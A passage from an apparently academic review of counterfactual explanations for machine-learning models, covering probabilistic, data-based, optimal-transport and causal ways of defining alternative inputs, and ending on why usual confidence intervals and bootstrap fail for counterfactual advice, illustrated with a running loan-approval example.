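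To keep the original digit recognisable, they changed the distance term. Squared distance treats a digit moved a few pixels to the left as a very different image, though people see the same digit. So they trained a generative model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of the original image and used its distribution instead of the normal distribution. They made 1,800 attacks with each method, tuned so that people still recognised the original digit in about 90 percent of them. With the learned distance, 61.4 percent of the images also fooled a second network that had no defences, compared with 17.4 percent for the normal distribution. But the new method also discarded draws that failed to fool the first network and used an auxiliary classifier to choose among the rest, so the distance term may not explain all of the improvement.

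In their experiments on photographs, raising the weight on the goal, c₂, from 5 to 20 increased the average success rate against other classifiers from 51.6 to 59.6 percent, but also made the alterations easier to spot. People who saw the original and altered photographs side by side picked the wrong one as altered in 31.2 percent of cases at the lowest setting and 25.4 percent at the highest. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

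*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the product of the distance and victim distributions but replaces the single original image with a concept, such as one particular corgi in many poses and settings. The distance distribution is proportional to exp(−βD(x′, μ)), where μ is its centre. The derivative of its divergence from the victim distribution with respect to β is the average distance from μ under the victim distribution minus the average under the distance distribution. As long as the first average is larger, lowering β widens the distance distribution and brings it closer to the victim distribution, so it tends to contain more images that fool the classifier.

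An attacker gains from this as long as the corgi remains the same corgi. Widening the prior in the loan example, with refused draws removed, has a similar effect:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Draws approved | Mean of the approved draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7% | (0.98, 0.49) |
| 1 | 18.6% | (1.29, 0.64) |
| 2 | 32.7% | (1.97, 0.99) |

The nearest approved point is (0.8, 0.4) in every row. With the widest prior, the lender would approve almost a third of the draws, but reaching their mean would require more than twice the necessary change, so the higher share of approved draws doesn't help the applicant.

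### Drawing samples and choosing one

Kinjo approximates the posterior by drawing many candidates from the prior, running the model on each, and weighting each candidate by exp(−ηℓ). He then resamples the candidates with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The procedure doesn't use the model's derivatives, so it also works for models built from decision trees.

An applicant may still want one answer, and there are several rules for choosing it. One takes the mean of the sample and another takes the mode. A third, the tail-risk rule, assumes that people carry out recommendations imperfectly. It adds random noise to each candidate many times, averages the worst tenth of the resulting losses, and selects the candidate with the lowest average.

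In his simulations the outcome is a number, and the goal is to reach the 90th percentile of the training outcomes. The loss is the squared difference between the model's prediction and that goal. With two features, one of which enters the true formula as a square, the inputs that reach the goal form curved and separate regions. He used 20,000 candidates and 2,000 posterior draws there, and 35,000 and 3,000 with ten features, always with η = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1. He also minimised the objective directly from 20 starting points. In the results below, distance is the size of the change, and robustness is the share of slightly perturbed versions of the answer that still count as successful:

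| Rule | Loss, 2 features | Distance, 2 features | Robustness, 2 features | Loss, 10 features | Distance, 10 features | Robustness, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.65 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Estimated mode | 0.43 | 1.13 | 0.455 | 1.82 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Tail-risk rule | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.465 | 0.04 | 3.25 | 0.975 |
| Direct minimisation | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.485 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.54 |

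The mean fails with two features because it lies between the original input and the main group of successful alternatives, in a region where the model's output is far from the goal. This problem cannot occur in the loan example because the approved region is a half-plane, so an average of approved points is always approved.

The estimated mode also performs poorly. With two features its loss of 0.43 exceeds Kinjo's success threshold of 0.25, and with ten features it is the worst of all the rules. Direct minimisation of the same objective succeeded both times, so the fault lies in how he located the mode, not in his theorem. He estimated the density from how closely the draws were packed together, which he acknowledges works badly in ten dimensions. He didn't need this estimate, because the formula exp(−(ηℓ + d)) gives the density at every draw up to a constant. He could have found the best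 draw by comparing those values.

The tail-risk rule reaches the goal, and with ten features it withstands perturbation far better than direct minimisation. With two features, direct minimisation does better on all three measures, but the differences in robustness are too small to interpret, because each figure comes from 200 random perturbations and so has a standard error of about 0.035.

The rule also selects large changes because it compares candidates only by their losses. A random draw from the ten-dimensional prior lies about 3.1 from the original on average, so an answer at 3.25 is no closer than an alternative picked without regard to the goal. Distance affects only which candidates appear in the sample, and a larger sample would include more distant points.

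All these figures come from one preprint. Each of the two simulations uses one factual input and a fixed random seed (42), so they do not show how much the results vary between inputs or runs. Kinjo reports averages over many inputs only in a test of several values of η and in an application to Google search data.

### Settings that data cannot correct

The search data show how much the units of the loss matter. Kinjo predicts monthly Japanese interest in the manga series *One Piece*, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the previous month's searches for related terms. A prediction counts as a success if it is within about 3.9 points of the goal, a squared error of 15. (The two-feature model's predictions typically miss the actual figure by about 7.6 points.) With η = 1, a draw at the edge of success has exp(−15), or about three ten-millionths, of the weight of one that hits the goal exactly. Unsurprisingly,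 all the posterior draws succeeded for every month he examined.

In the simulation with two features, a draw at the edge of success keeps 78 percent of the weight of a perfect draw, and only 44 percent of posterior draws succeeded. η was 1 in both cases. If Google had published its index on a scale from 0 to 10, every loss would have been a hundred times smaller, and the posterior would have given correspondingly more weight to draws that missed the target. A "success probability" from such a posterior therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of η. In Kinjo's test on five simulated inputs, this probability rose from 0.09 to 0.68 as η increased from 0 to 2.

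Statisticians face the same problem when they use Gibbs distributions to learn about parameters. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) sets the learning rate by matching the information in the posterior to that in a form of bootstrap, and warns that too high a rate overstates the information in the data. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) describes several other methods, which serve different goals and so can give different results.

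Such methods seem hard to apply to a counterfactual. A loss summed over a thousand customers contains information about a parameter, and one can ask whether the posterior overstates that information. The loss of a counterfactual depends on only one model and one desired output, so no further observations could show that η was too high or the prior too wide. Kinjo leaves the choice of η to future work and does not claim that the guarantees known for parameters hold for counterfactuals.

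The scale used to record a feature also matters. Suppose the lender's standardised income is based on the logarithm of income in pounds, and one standard deviation is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, or about 65 percent more money. We can describe the same posterior with income in pounds. A density is a probability per unit, and one standard deviation covers more pounds at high incomes than at low ones, so changing the unit to pounds makes the density relatively higher at lower incomes. With the refused draws removed, the mode moves from (0.8, 0.4) to a point that is (0.7, 0.6) in standardised units.

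The applicant and the lender have not changed, and the lender would still approve 18.6 percent of prior draws. Minimising the original distance also still gives (0.8, 0.4), whatever unit the record uses. The mode and the closest counterfactual are therefore equivalent only on the scale the analyst used to write down the prior. Converting pounds to euros would not affect this equivalence, because it stretches every part of the scale equally.

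Features that the model ignores cause a more practical problem. The nearest approved point does not change them, but a posterior draw changes them as much as a prior draw does. This would happen to the number of pets, for example, if the lender also recorded it and the model gave it no weight. For a standard normal prior, the average absolute change is √(2/π), or about 0.80 standard deviations, and no value of η reduces it.

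In Kinjo's simulation with ten features, three have no effect on the outcome, yet the posterior moved them by 0.77 to 0.81 on average. He uses this as a baseline for judging the other features. Only one stands out, at 1.04, and another feature that does affect the outcome moved by 0.76, slightly less than the irrelevant ones. The posterior's total variance was 9.69, compared with 10 for the prior, so conditioning on the goal hardly narrowed the distribution. An applicant who received a single draw as her explanation would see changes to many features that played no part in the decision. Freiesleben warned that people tend to read every change as a reason.

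### Several valid answers, or doubt about one

Kinjo's posterior for a single model only helps to choose among valid solutions, so its spread would remain even if the true relationship between inputs and outcome were known. A 95 percent region of this posterior would contain 95 percent of the total weight on the alternatives. It would not be a confidence region for the limit model's nearest approved point.

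McAlinn and Takanashi similarly distinguish belief posteriors, which express what someone believes about an unknown quantity, from decision posteriors, which are rules for choosing at random. Under their formal test, a loss can act as a likelihood if exp(−ηℓ) has the same sum over all possible data for every candidate.

Kinjo's squared-error loss passes this test if the desired output y′ takes the place of the data, since the total is √(π/η) for every input. The posterior over counterfactuals is still a decision posterior, because y′ is an output the applicant wants, and nobody obtained it by drawing a record and measuring the model's output. The algebra would also permit a reading in which someone drew a record from the prior, measured the model's output for it with normally distributed error, and found y′. Under that reading, the posterior would give the probability that each record was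 the one drawn.

Using several models does introduce doubt about a fact. Kinjo combines the three best models by averaging their weights exp(−ηℓ) at each candidate. With two features, this made little difference, as the share of successful draws fell from 0.443 to 0.434 and the total variance rose from 2.46 to 2.51. With ten features, the share fell from 0.60 to 0.49. Kinjo takes a growing variance as a sign that the models disagree, but here it fell slightly, from 9.69 to 9.60. The clearest signal was in the search data, where the 90th percentile of the loss with two features rose on average from 2.1 to 52.

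As Kinjo acknowledges, such an average also favours alternatives that succeed under at least one model. Suppose a second lending model has the same weights as the first but a constant of −0.5 instead of −1. It approves 32.7 percent of the prior draws. If η is very large and both models count equally, the first model, which is stricter, refuses 28 percent of the draws from the mixture. We therefore still need to estimate whether a particular counterfactual stays valid under other models.

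In *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2023), Raman, Magazzeni and Shah had already built a more elaborate Bayesian model than Kinjo's. They multiply a prior over changes by the classifier's probability of the desired decision and by a term that decreases with distance. A probability p equals exp(−(−log p)), so the result is again a Gibbs distribution, with −log p as the loss and η = 1.

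The main difference is the prior, which has three levels. A subgroup's typical change varies around the whole population's, and an individual's change varies around her subgroup's. Training data help to estimate the upper levels. Users can also rule out a decrease in age or make certain jobs less likely. For a 69-year-old self-employed salesman who the classifier predicted would earn less than $50,000 a year, the method's suggestions included a professional degree, a blue-collar job with 43 hours a week, and a white-collar job with a master's degree and 25 hours a week. He may well find this list more useful than the single nearest point.

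Raman and colleagues compared their draws with Wachter and colleagues' search on three datasets. They count a person as covered if at least one draw gets the desired decision, and they measure closeness by the nearest draw. Both measures favour a method that produces up to 1,000 draws per person. Even so, coverage was about the same (94 to 100 percent for the draws and 91 to 100 percent for the search), and the nearest draw was farther away on all three datasets (1.8 against 1.2 for the search on Adult). The draws differed from one another much more than the results of repeated searches, which was the purpose of the method. The sampler follows the classifier's derivatives, so unlike Kinjo's, it cannot handle tree-based models. Raman and colleagues also concede that it may be too slow for real-time use.

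They present variances and credible intervals (ranges that contain a stated share of the posterior) as measures of uncertainty in the estimates. But the classifier is fixed, so a wide interval for an individual's working hours mostly means that many different hours are compatible with the desired decision and the prior. Sampling runs from four starting points gave similar results, which supports the computation but doesn't justify the choice of prior. Their fairness analysis calls for the same caution. On Adult, the cost of recourse was 5.42 for men and 5.09 for women, each give or take about 1. The difference of 0.33 is small compared with that spread, and the spread would change with the priors.

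## Defining alternative inputs from data or a causal model

A reference distribution built only from distance treats income and savings as unrelated. In real data they usually rise together, so some combinations are common and others are rare. Suppose standardised income and savings have a correlation of 0.6 among the lender's past applicants. The correlation changes which alternatives count as close or realistic, but how it should change the advice depends on why income and savings rise together.

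### Measuring distance with the data's covariance

The simplest use of the correlation is to replace Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, x′)² = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of past applicants. A change counts for less in directions where real applicants vary a lot. For a linear score with weights w, the shortest route to approval runs in the direction Σw. In the loan example Σw is (1.3, 1.1), and a change of that size raises the score by 1.85. The average applicant needs to raise her score by 1, so the nearest approved point is (1.3, 1.1)/1.85, or (0.70, 0.59), instead of (0.80, 0.40). She would now need less income and more savings than under the earlier advice, because people with higher incomes usually have higher savings too. Converting pounds to euros doesn't change this distance, so there is no need to choose a scale for each feature.

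Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, derive a distance of this kind from a probability model. They object that a prior centred on the applicant can put most of its weight where there are hardly any real records. In their model the factual input x and the alternative x′ are two draws from the same normal population, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance between the two draws is αΣ, where α lies between 0 and 1. Given x, the alternative then has the distribution

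x′ | x ~ Normal( (1 − α)μ + αx, (1 − α²)Σ )

The alternative is nearly identical to the applicant when α is close to 1, and is drawn from the population independently of the applicant when α = 0.

For any α below 1, the centre of this distribution lies between the applicant and the average person. This makes no difference to an applicant who is already average, but it does to one with an income of 1 and savings of −1, whose score is −0.5. With plain Mahalanobis distance, her counterfactual is (1.35, −0.70). With α = 0.3, the search starts from (0.3, −0.3) and ends at (0.90, 0.21). That may be a fair description of an approved person who resembles her, but it is odd advice because she would have to earn slightly less.

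Williams and colleagues used their distance in four existing search methods and tested them on four tabular datasets. They measured the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data that had the desired label. For the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the share rose from 6 to 12 percent on Adult and from 18 to 42 percent on a rice dataset. Most neighbours on Adult still had the wrong label. The generative method C-CHVAE reached 100 percent on Adult, but its counterfactuals were much farther from the original records. The shares may be low partly because Williams and colleagues tuned every method to stay as close to the original as possible.

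They also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two explanations they found more satisfying. They expected people to prefer FACE, which moves from one real record to the next until it reaches one with the desired label. In 1,484 comparisons on three datasets, the only statistically significant preference was for a method that ignores plausibility over FACE, on synthetic lung cancer data. Each participant answered 12 questions, so the evidence for even this preference is weaker than it would appear in a test that treats the answers as independent. When participants explained their choices on the Adult dataset, at least 40 answers praised an explanation for giving more detail or more changes, and only 8 praised one for making fewer changes. Closeness, which nearly every search method tries to achieve, may matter less to readers than researchers assume.

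### Drawing alternatives from a model of the data

A normal distribution fits many datasets poorly, especially those with categories such as job or country. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch et al., 2024) instead uses an adversarial random forest. A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees. This one is trained to distinguish real records from synthetic ones whose features were drawn independently of each other. The method then makes more realistic synthetic records by mixing feature values only among records that end up in the same leaf (the end of a branch). It trains a new forest on these and repeats the process until the forest can no longer distinguish real from synthetic records. Features within a leaf are then roughly independent, so the estimated density is a weighted sum over leaves, where each leaf contributes a product of one-feature densities.

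This structure makes conditional sampling easy. Dandl and colleagues add the model's prediction to the records as a feature. They can fix some features at the applicant's values, require the desired prediction, and draw the remaining features. The forest only approximates the model, so they run the model on every draw and discard those that don't get the desired prediction. They keep each remaining draw unless another is at least as good on closeness, plausibility and number of changed features, and better on at least one of them.

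In the loan example, applicants with savings of 0 have incomes with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. The lender would approve 10.6 percent of them, and those approved have an average income of 1.38. Among applicants with an income of 0, the lender would approve only 0.6 percent. These figures describe people who already have such records. They do not show how someone's savings would change if she raised her income.

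Dandl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 2 to 20 features, for which they knew the true density. Their counterfactuals were on average more plausible than those of the competing methods. The forest's density estimate had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real record. A record can be close to one real case even in a region where real cases are rare.

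Their example with real data is a Taiwanese coffee, grown at 800 metres, that a model classed as bad. One counterfactual changed only the altitude, to 953 metres. Another moved the coffee to Colombia, at 1,736 metres, and changed the variety from Typica to Caturra, the variety of most Colombian coffees in the data. A search that changed each feature separately might have kept Typica. The authors warn that plausible counterfactuals are not recommendations for action, because the farmer needs to know how growing the coffee at a higher altitude would affect it.

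### Changing a whole population

Some users want to explain a model's outputs for a whole population rather than for one person. A retailer, for example, may ask how its discounts and product recommendations would have to be distributed for its customers' predicted spending to follow a target pattern. *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (You, Cao et al., 2024) treats this as a search for an alternative population that resembles the real one but for which the model's outputs resemble the target.

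They measure resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest average cost of moving one distribution onto another. For a single quantity with squared distance as the cost, the best plan pairs the lowest value with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The result is the squared Wasserstein distance:

W² = ∫₀¹ ( F₁⁻¹(q) − F₂⁻¹(q) )² dq

where F⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the distribution lies. If three applicants have scores of −2, −1 and 0 and the target scores are 0, 0 and 1, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so W² = 2. With several features, You and colleagues project the records onto many random directions, compute W² for each direction and average the results. This is the sliced distance SW². If every applicant moved by (0.8, 0.4), it would be 0.4.

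The distance compares populations and does not track individuals. If a rich and a poor applicant exchanged records, both distances would remain at zero, even though the two applicants' circumstances would be very different. A distributional counterfactual therefore cannot be used to advise one applicant unless someone also decides which alternative record belongs to her.

You and colleagues have only samples of both populations, so they state their requirements as chance constraints, which must hold with at least a given probability. With X for the real population, X′ for the alternative one and Y* for the target outputs, they maximise P subject to

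P ≤ Pr[ SW²(X, X′) < Uₓ ]

P ≤ Pr[ W²(f(X′), Y*) < Uᵧ ]

P ≥ 1 − α/2

The user chooses the limits Uₓ and Uᵧ. With α = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, each requirement must hold with a probability of at least 95 percent, which guarantees that both hold together with a probability of at least 90 percent.

To check the constraints, they compute an upper confidence limit for each distance. They first put a band around each quantile function. One standard band, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, extends √(log(4/α)/(2n)) to either side of each quantile level. For 100 records and α = 0.1 this is 0.136, so the population median could lie anywhere between the 36th and 64th percentiles of the sample. With 10,000 records the band narrows to 0.014. At each level u they then take the largest difference D(u) that the two bands allow, and average over the middle of the distribution:

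upper limit = 1/(1 − 2δ) × ∫ D(u)² du, for u from δ to 1 − δ

The formula printed in the paper omits the square, but the text of its proof requires it. You (2025), in conference slides with the same title, also applies the bound to the squared difference. Without the square, the limit is too low wherever D(u) exceeds 1. The averaging also excludes a share δ at each end of the distribution, so it could miss a large change among the richest few applicants.

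A more serious objection is that the band is valid for independent draws from a fixed population, and the alternative records are not independent draws. An algorithm moves them together to reduce the two distances, recomputes the limits at every step, and accepts the result if both limits are low enough. Because the algorithm repeatedly checks the limits while adjusting the data to pass them, the limits may no longer have 95 percent coverage. They also treat the model as fixed, so they do not account for sampling error in its weights.

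The new method works well as a search method. You et al. compared it with three others on COMPAS and on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, using three types of model. It moved 91 to 100 percent of the records into the desired class, while DiCE, which searches for each person separately, moved 0.1 to 100 percent. GLOBE, which moves a whole group in one direction, also often succeeded, but the populations it produced could be very far from the real one. On HELOC with a neural network, the distance was 8.5 for GLOBE and 0.20 for the new method. Comparing distances favours the new method because it minimises this distance directly.

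For 100 people from German Credit, You et al. found an alternative population whose average predicted risk was 17.5 percent, down from 31.3 percent. The alternative population also showed a strange pattern in which asking for more credit lowered the predicted risk for younger borrowers. The researchers think the model learned this from many people in their twenties who had taken small loans and whose records were marked as high risk because of their age. The finding is useful to the bank, but it would be terrible advice for a young borrower, even though the alternative population looks much like the real one.

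The original algorithm works only with differentiable models. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *DISCOVER*. Their version finds the few records that contribute most to the two distances, proposes several random edits to them and keeps the best. They claim the closest match to the target outputs in every test with tree-based models, but in their own HELOC results GLOBE's match was closer (0.114 against 0.160), though it changed the inputs far more. The confidence limits are unchanged, so the same objection applies.

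### Pairing people across groups

Optimal transport can also match a person to an alternative record. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) start from statements such as "if I were a woman, I would be 190 cm tall", which a man of that height gets if he changes only his recorded sex. They propose pairing the members of two observed groups so that one whole group maps onto the other. Suppose men average 178 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, and women average 165 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm. If both heights are normally distributed, optimal transport pairs the 190 cm man, who is 1.5 standard deviations above the male average, with a woman of 174 cm.

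You and colleagues search for a population that nobody has observed, whereas De Lara and colleagues need data on both groups and choose only how to pair their members. Every alternative is therefore realistic, and no causal model is necessary. But many pairings would map one group onto the other, and the data give no reason to prefer the one with the lowest transport cost. De Lara and colleagues defend it by proving that, for squared distance, it gives the same counterfactuals as certain causal models, including the common linear ones with additive noise. Anyone who relies on that result must still assume that such a causal model is roughly right.

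### Changing a cause or changing the background

A structural causal model states these assumptions openly. It consists of background factors, which the model does not explain, and equations that compute each feature from its causes and its own background factors. One such model for the loan applicants is

income = U₁

savings = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Both features then have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone.

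To compute an interventional counterfactual, we infer the applicant's background factors from her record, intervene on the feature she would change, and recompute the other features with the same background factors. The average applicant has U₁ = U₂ = 0. If she raises her income by t, her savings rise by 0.6t and her score becomes −1 + 1.3t. She therefore needs to raise her income by 0.77, which takes her to (0.77, 0.46).

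The same correlation could have a common cause, such as a well-off family that pays for an education and also gives money. A pay rise then does not change her savings, and she needs an increase of 1.0. If the lender wrongly tells her that 0.77 is enough, she will score −0.23 and be refused again. Records of income and savings alone cannot show which model is right. An experiment could, for instance by raising some people's incomes at random and then checking their savings.

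Backtracking counterfactuals instead keep every causal equation and change the background factors to values for which the lender would have approved the loan. In the first model, an applicant with background factors u₁ and u₂ has a score of −1 + 1.3u₁ + 0.4u₂. The smallest change in Euclidean distance that brings this score to 0 sets u₁ = 0.70 and u₂ = 0.22. With these values, the causal equations give an income of 0.70 and savings of 0.59.

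Mahalanobis distance gave the same point. This is because, when a linear model turns independent background factors of variance 1 into features with covariance Σ, the smallest background change that produces a given change in the features has exactly the Mahalanobis length. The common-cause model therefore also gives (0.70, 0.59). In this special case, the backtracking answer depends only on the covariance, whereas the interventional answer depends on the direction of causation.

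The two kinds of counterfactual suit different purposes. A backtracking counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan if your circumstances had been such that you earned and saved more" may help explain a refusal, but the applicant cannot act on it because nobody can change her family background or her first job. Backtracking also needs a distribution over alternative background factors, and the analyst must choose how strongly it favours factors close to the applicant's own. If that distribution is normal and centred on her own factors, a linear model again gives a Gibbs distribution, with half the squared Mahalanobis distance as its energy. An intervention needs no such choice once someone has decided which feature to change. Any remaining spread in the result comes from background factors that her record does not reveal.

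### What no data can settle

Even unlimited experiments may leave an individual's counterfactual open. Suppose that every applicant has an income of 0.5, and that savings are either high (1) or low (−1). The lender approves those with high savings, whose score is 0, and refuses the others, whose score is −1. Half of the applicants, chosen by coin toss, have taken a course in managing money. Each applicant also has a background factor U, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two causal models describe how savings come about:

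| U | Savings without the course (both models) | Savings with the course, model A | Savings with the course, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | low |
| 2 | high | high | high |
| 3 | low | high | high |
| 4 | low | low | high |

In both models, half of the people who did not take the course have high savings, as do three quarters of those who took it. Assigning people to the course at random produces the same shares, and changing people's savings directly has no effect on who took the course. The two models thus agree on all observations and experiments.

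An applicant who did not take the course, has low savings and was refused a loan must have a U of 3 or 4. The probability that the course would have got her the loan is 50 percent under model A and 100 percent under model B. The course also hurts nobody under model A, but it hurts a quarter of the population under model B.

Distinguishing the models would require seeing the same person with and without the course at the same time. Experiments show how savings are distributed in each situation, but not how the two outcomes pair up within one person. De Lara and colleagues' method would produce model A, because model A moves the fewest people from one level of savings to the other. Model A may well be more believable than model B, but the reason for believing it has to come from outside the data. The data establish only that the probability for this applicant lies between 50 and 100 percent.

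### Recourse without the true equations

Karimi and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. In the same paper, they propose two ways of giving advice that will probably work. Both assume that the lender at least knows which features cause which.

The first assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Under this assumption, the applicant's background factor is the difference between her actual value and the function's value, which excludes models such as A and B. The function remains uncertain, so Karimi and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution over functions, and average over the functions that fit the data. They then look for the action that requires the least effort among those whose expected approval probability exceeds one half by a chosen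 multiple of its standard deviation.

A simpler calculation for the loan example shows how much such caution increases the required change. Suppose the effect of income on savings is uncertain given the data, with a normal distribution centered on 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An income rise of 0.77 then has only a 50 percent chance of success, and the applicant needs a rise of 0.88 for a 95 percent chance.

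The second approach makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It considers everyone who shares the features that the action would leave unchanged, without using the individual's background factors. For the money course, this gives 75 percent, the share of all people who have high savings after taking it. An experiment can confirm this figure, but the figure doesn't account for this applicant's low savings without the course. In the income example, the approach must allow for the full spread of savings among people with a given income, so even if the effect of 0.6 were known exactly, a 95 percent probability of approval would require a rise of 1.28.

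An applicant may reasonably prefer the target of 0.88 to 1.28, but the lower target depends on more assumptions. If the correlation between income and savings is due to a common cause, she will still be refused after a rise of 0.88. The 95 percent figure does not include the risk that the causal arrows are wrong.

### Inputs that real data leave out

Reference distributions fitted to data cause a different problem for adversarial explanations. Suppose that another lender records income twice, once as the applicant declares it and once from her payslip. The two standardised figures have a correlation of 0.999. With features this similar, training can easily produce a strange pair of weights, for example

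score = −1 + 3 × declared income − 2 × payslip income

For honest applicants this hardly differs from −1 + income, so the model may predict well. But an average applicant gets the loan if she overstates her declared income by a third of a standard deviation without changing her payslip.

Among real applicants, the gap between the two figures has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a gap of a third is more than seven times as large. If the figures follow a normal distribution, about one applicant in 20 trillion would have such a gap in that direction. Under Mahalanobis distance, the average applicant moves to (0.99, 0.99) instead, which amounts to earning one standard deviation more. That is sensible advice for her, but it hides the weakness the lender most needs to know about.

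Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets, which suggests that the conflict is general. Williams and colleagues say that, for complex data such as images, counterfactuals without an effective prior are functionally equivalent to adversarial perturbations. A good prior steers the search away from the very inputs that an adversarial explanation is about. Dandl and colleagues also doubt that an alternative should always stay close to the data. They suggest that if a different prediction is only available where the model extrapolates, the counterfactual may have to lie there.

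A data-based distribution can still be used to estimate how often such inputs arise by accident, but estimating so small a probability requires special methods and a density that is accurate far from the data. A forest fitted to 5,000 records cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 20 trillion. The accidental frequency also does not measure the danger from someone who falsifies her application. Describing that danger requires a reference distribution that covers the changes she could make to the form, however rare they are among honest applicants.

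## Confidence intervals and tests for a counterfactual, and why the usual ones fail

Whichever reference distribution is chosen, what the lender tells the applicant about the limit model is still subject to sampling error. An interval of two standard errors to either side usually works for an average, but it can be badly wrong for a counterfactual, even if the model is linear and only one feature changes.

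### A gap divided by a slope

Suppose the average applicant can change only her savings. Her score is 1 short of approval and each standard deviation of savings adds 0.5, so she needs two standard deviations more. Both numbers are estimates, and the target quantity is their ratio in the limit model:

θ = gap / slope

Let the gap and the slope each have a standard error (SE) of 0.2, with normally distributed errors and no covariance. The usual approximation, called the delta method, treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimate:

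SE(θ)² ≈ SE(gap)² / slope² + gap² × SE(slope)² / slope⁴ = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80

The standard error is therefore 0.89, and the 95 percent interval is 2 ± 1.75, or 0.25 to 3.75.

But the ratio is far from linear in the slope here. If the true slope is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the applicant needs 1.1 standard deviations instead of 2. If it is 0.1, she needs 10. The interval is symmetric even though the possible errors are lopsided. If the true gap and slope are 1 and 0.5, the interval misses the correct answer in about 9 percent of training sets instead of 5, nearly always because the whole interval is too low, which leads the applicant to save too little.

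The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to avoid the approximation. If a candidate value θ is correct, then gap − θ × slope is zero in the limit model. This is an ordinary difference between two estimates, so its standard error is exact. (With covariance, the squared standard error also includes −2θ times the covariance.) Fieller's 95 percent set contains every θ for which the estimated difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

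(1 − 0.5θ)² ≤ 1.96² × (0.04 + 0.04θ²)

Collecting terms gives 0.096θ² − θ + 0.846 ≤ 0, which holds for θ between 0.93 and 9.45. The upper limit is the smallest amount of savings at which the lender can say, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the limit model would approve her. Hardly anyone has savings nine standard deviations above average, so the lender cannot promise her approval at any realistic level of savings.

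More customers help, and the two methods eventually agree:

| Standard error of gap and slope | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 to 3.75 | 0.93 to 9.45 |
| 0.1 (4 times the customers) | 1.12 to 2.88 | 1.34 to 3.38 |
| 0.02 (100 times the customers) | 1.82 to 2.18 | 1.84 to 2.19 |

If there are fewer customers and the slope's standard error is 0.3, the coefficient of θ² becomes negative, and Fieller's set consists of all values above 0.79 and all values below −11.2. The set has no upper limit because the slope is only 1.67 standard errors from zero. The data are compatible with savings having no effect, in which case no amount would be enough, and even with a slightly negative effect, in which case she would need to reduce her savings by a large amount. The delta method still gives a bounded interval, from −0.48 to 4.48.

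Any method that guarantees coverage must sometimes return an unbounded interval. Suppose a rule always returns a finite interval. If the true slope is zero, there is some number L such that the rule's intervals stay between −L and L in 99 percent of training sets. If the slope is instead positive but small enough, the applicant needs a change larger than L, yet the training data look nearly the same as before. The rule still returns intervals between −L and L about 99 percent of the time, and all of these miss the true value. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so an always-finite rule cannot guarantee any positive coverage. Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved this in 1987 for a class of problems that includes ratios. A lender can avoid the problem by ruling out very small slopes in advance, but its upper limit then comes from that assumption rather than from the data.

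The problem is less severe if the applicant can change every feature. Her Euclidean distance from the boundary is the gap divided by the length of the weight vector, and that length is clearly above zero if any one weight is.

### When two changes are almost equally good

Choosing between features causes a different problem. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, the nearest approved point changes only the feature with the larger slope. Suppose a lender estimates slopes of 0.52 for income and 0.50 for savings, with independent standard errors of 0.1, and knows the gap of 1 exactly. The lender tells the applicant to raise her income by 1.92 and leave her savings unchanged.

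The difference between the slopes is 0.02, and its standard error is 0.14. If the estimates are exactly right, another training set would reverse the order of the slopes 44 percent of the time. The lender would then tell her to raise her savings by about 2 and leave her income alone. The recommended income change is therefore either nearly 2 or 0, depending on the training set. Its average over many training sets is about 1, which almost no single training set would give, so an average with a standard error describes it poorly.

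The recommended amount is also biased, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose both true slopes are 0.50, so that she needs exactly 2 whichever feature she changes. The lender picks the larger estimate, which is too high whenever at least one of the two is, so the advice falls short in three quarters of training sets. It would fall short half the time with a single feature and 99.9 percent of the time with ten tied features.

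The bootstrap needs no formula, but it does not solve the problem, because its samples vary around the estimated slopes, not the true ones. Suppose the true slopes are both 0.50, but chance has produced estimates of 0.60 for income and 0.45 for the other feature. A difference at least this large arises in 29 percent of training sets. With these estimates, income has the larger slope in 86 percent of bootstrap samples, and the bootstrap estimates that the larger slope is too high by about 0.01, when it is actually too high by 0.10.

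A larger training set helps with this only if the true slopes differ. If they are equal, more data shrink the accidental difference between the estimates at the same rate as their errors, so the bootstrap still behaves as if one slope were modestly larger than the other.

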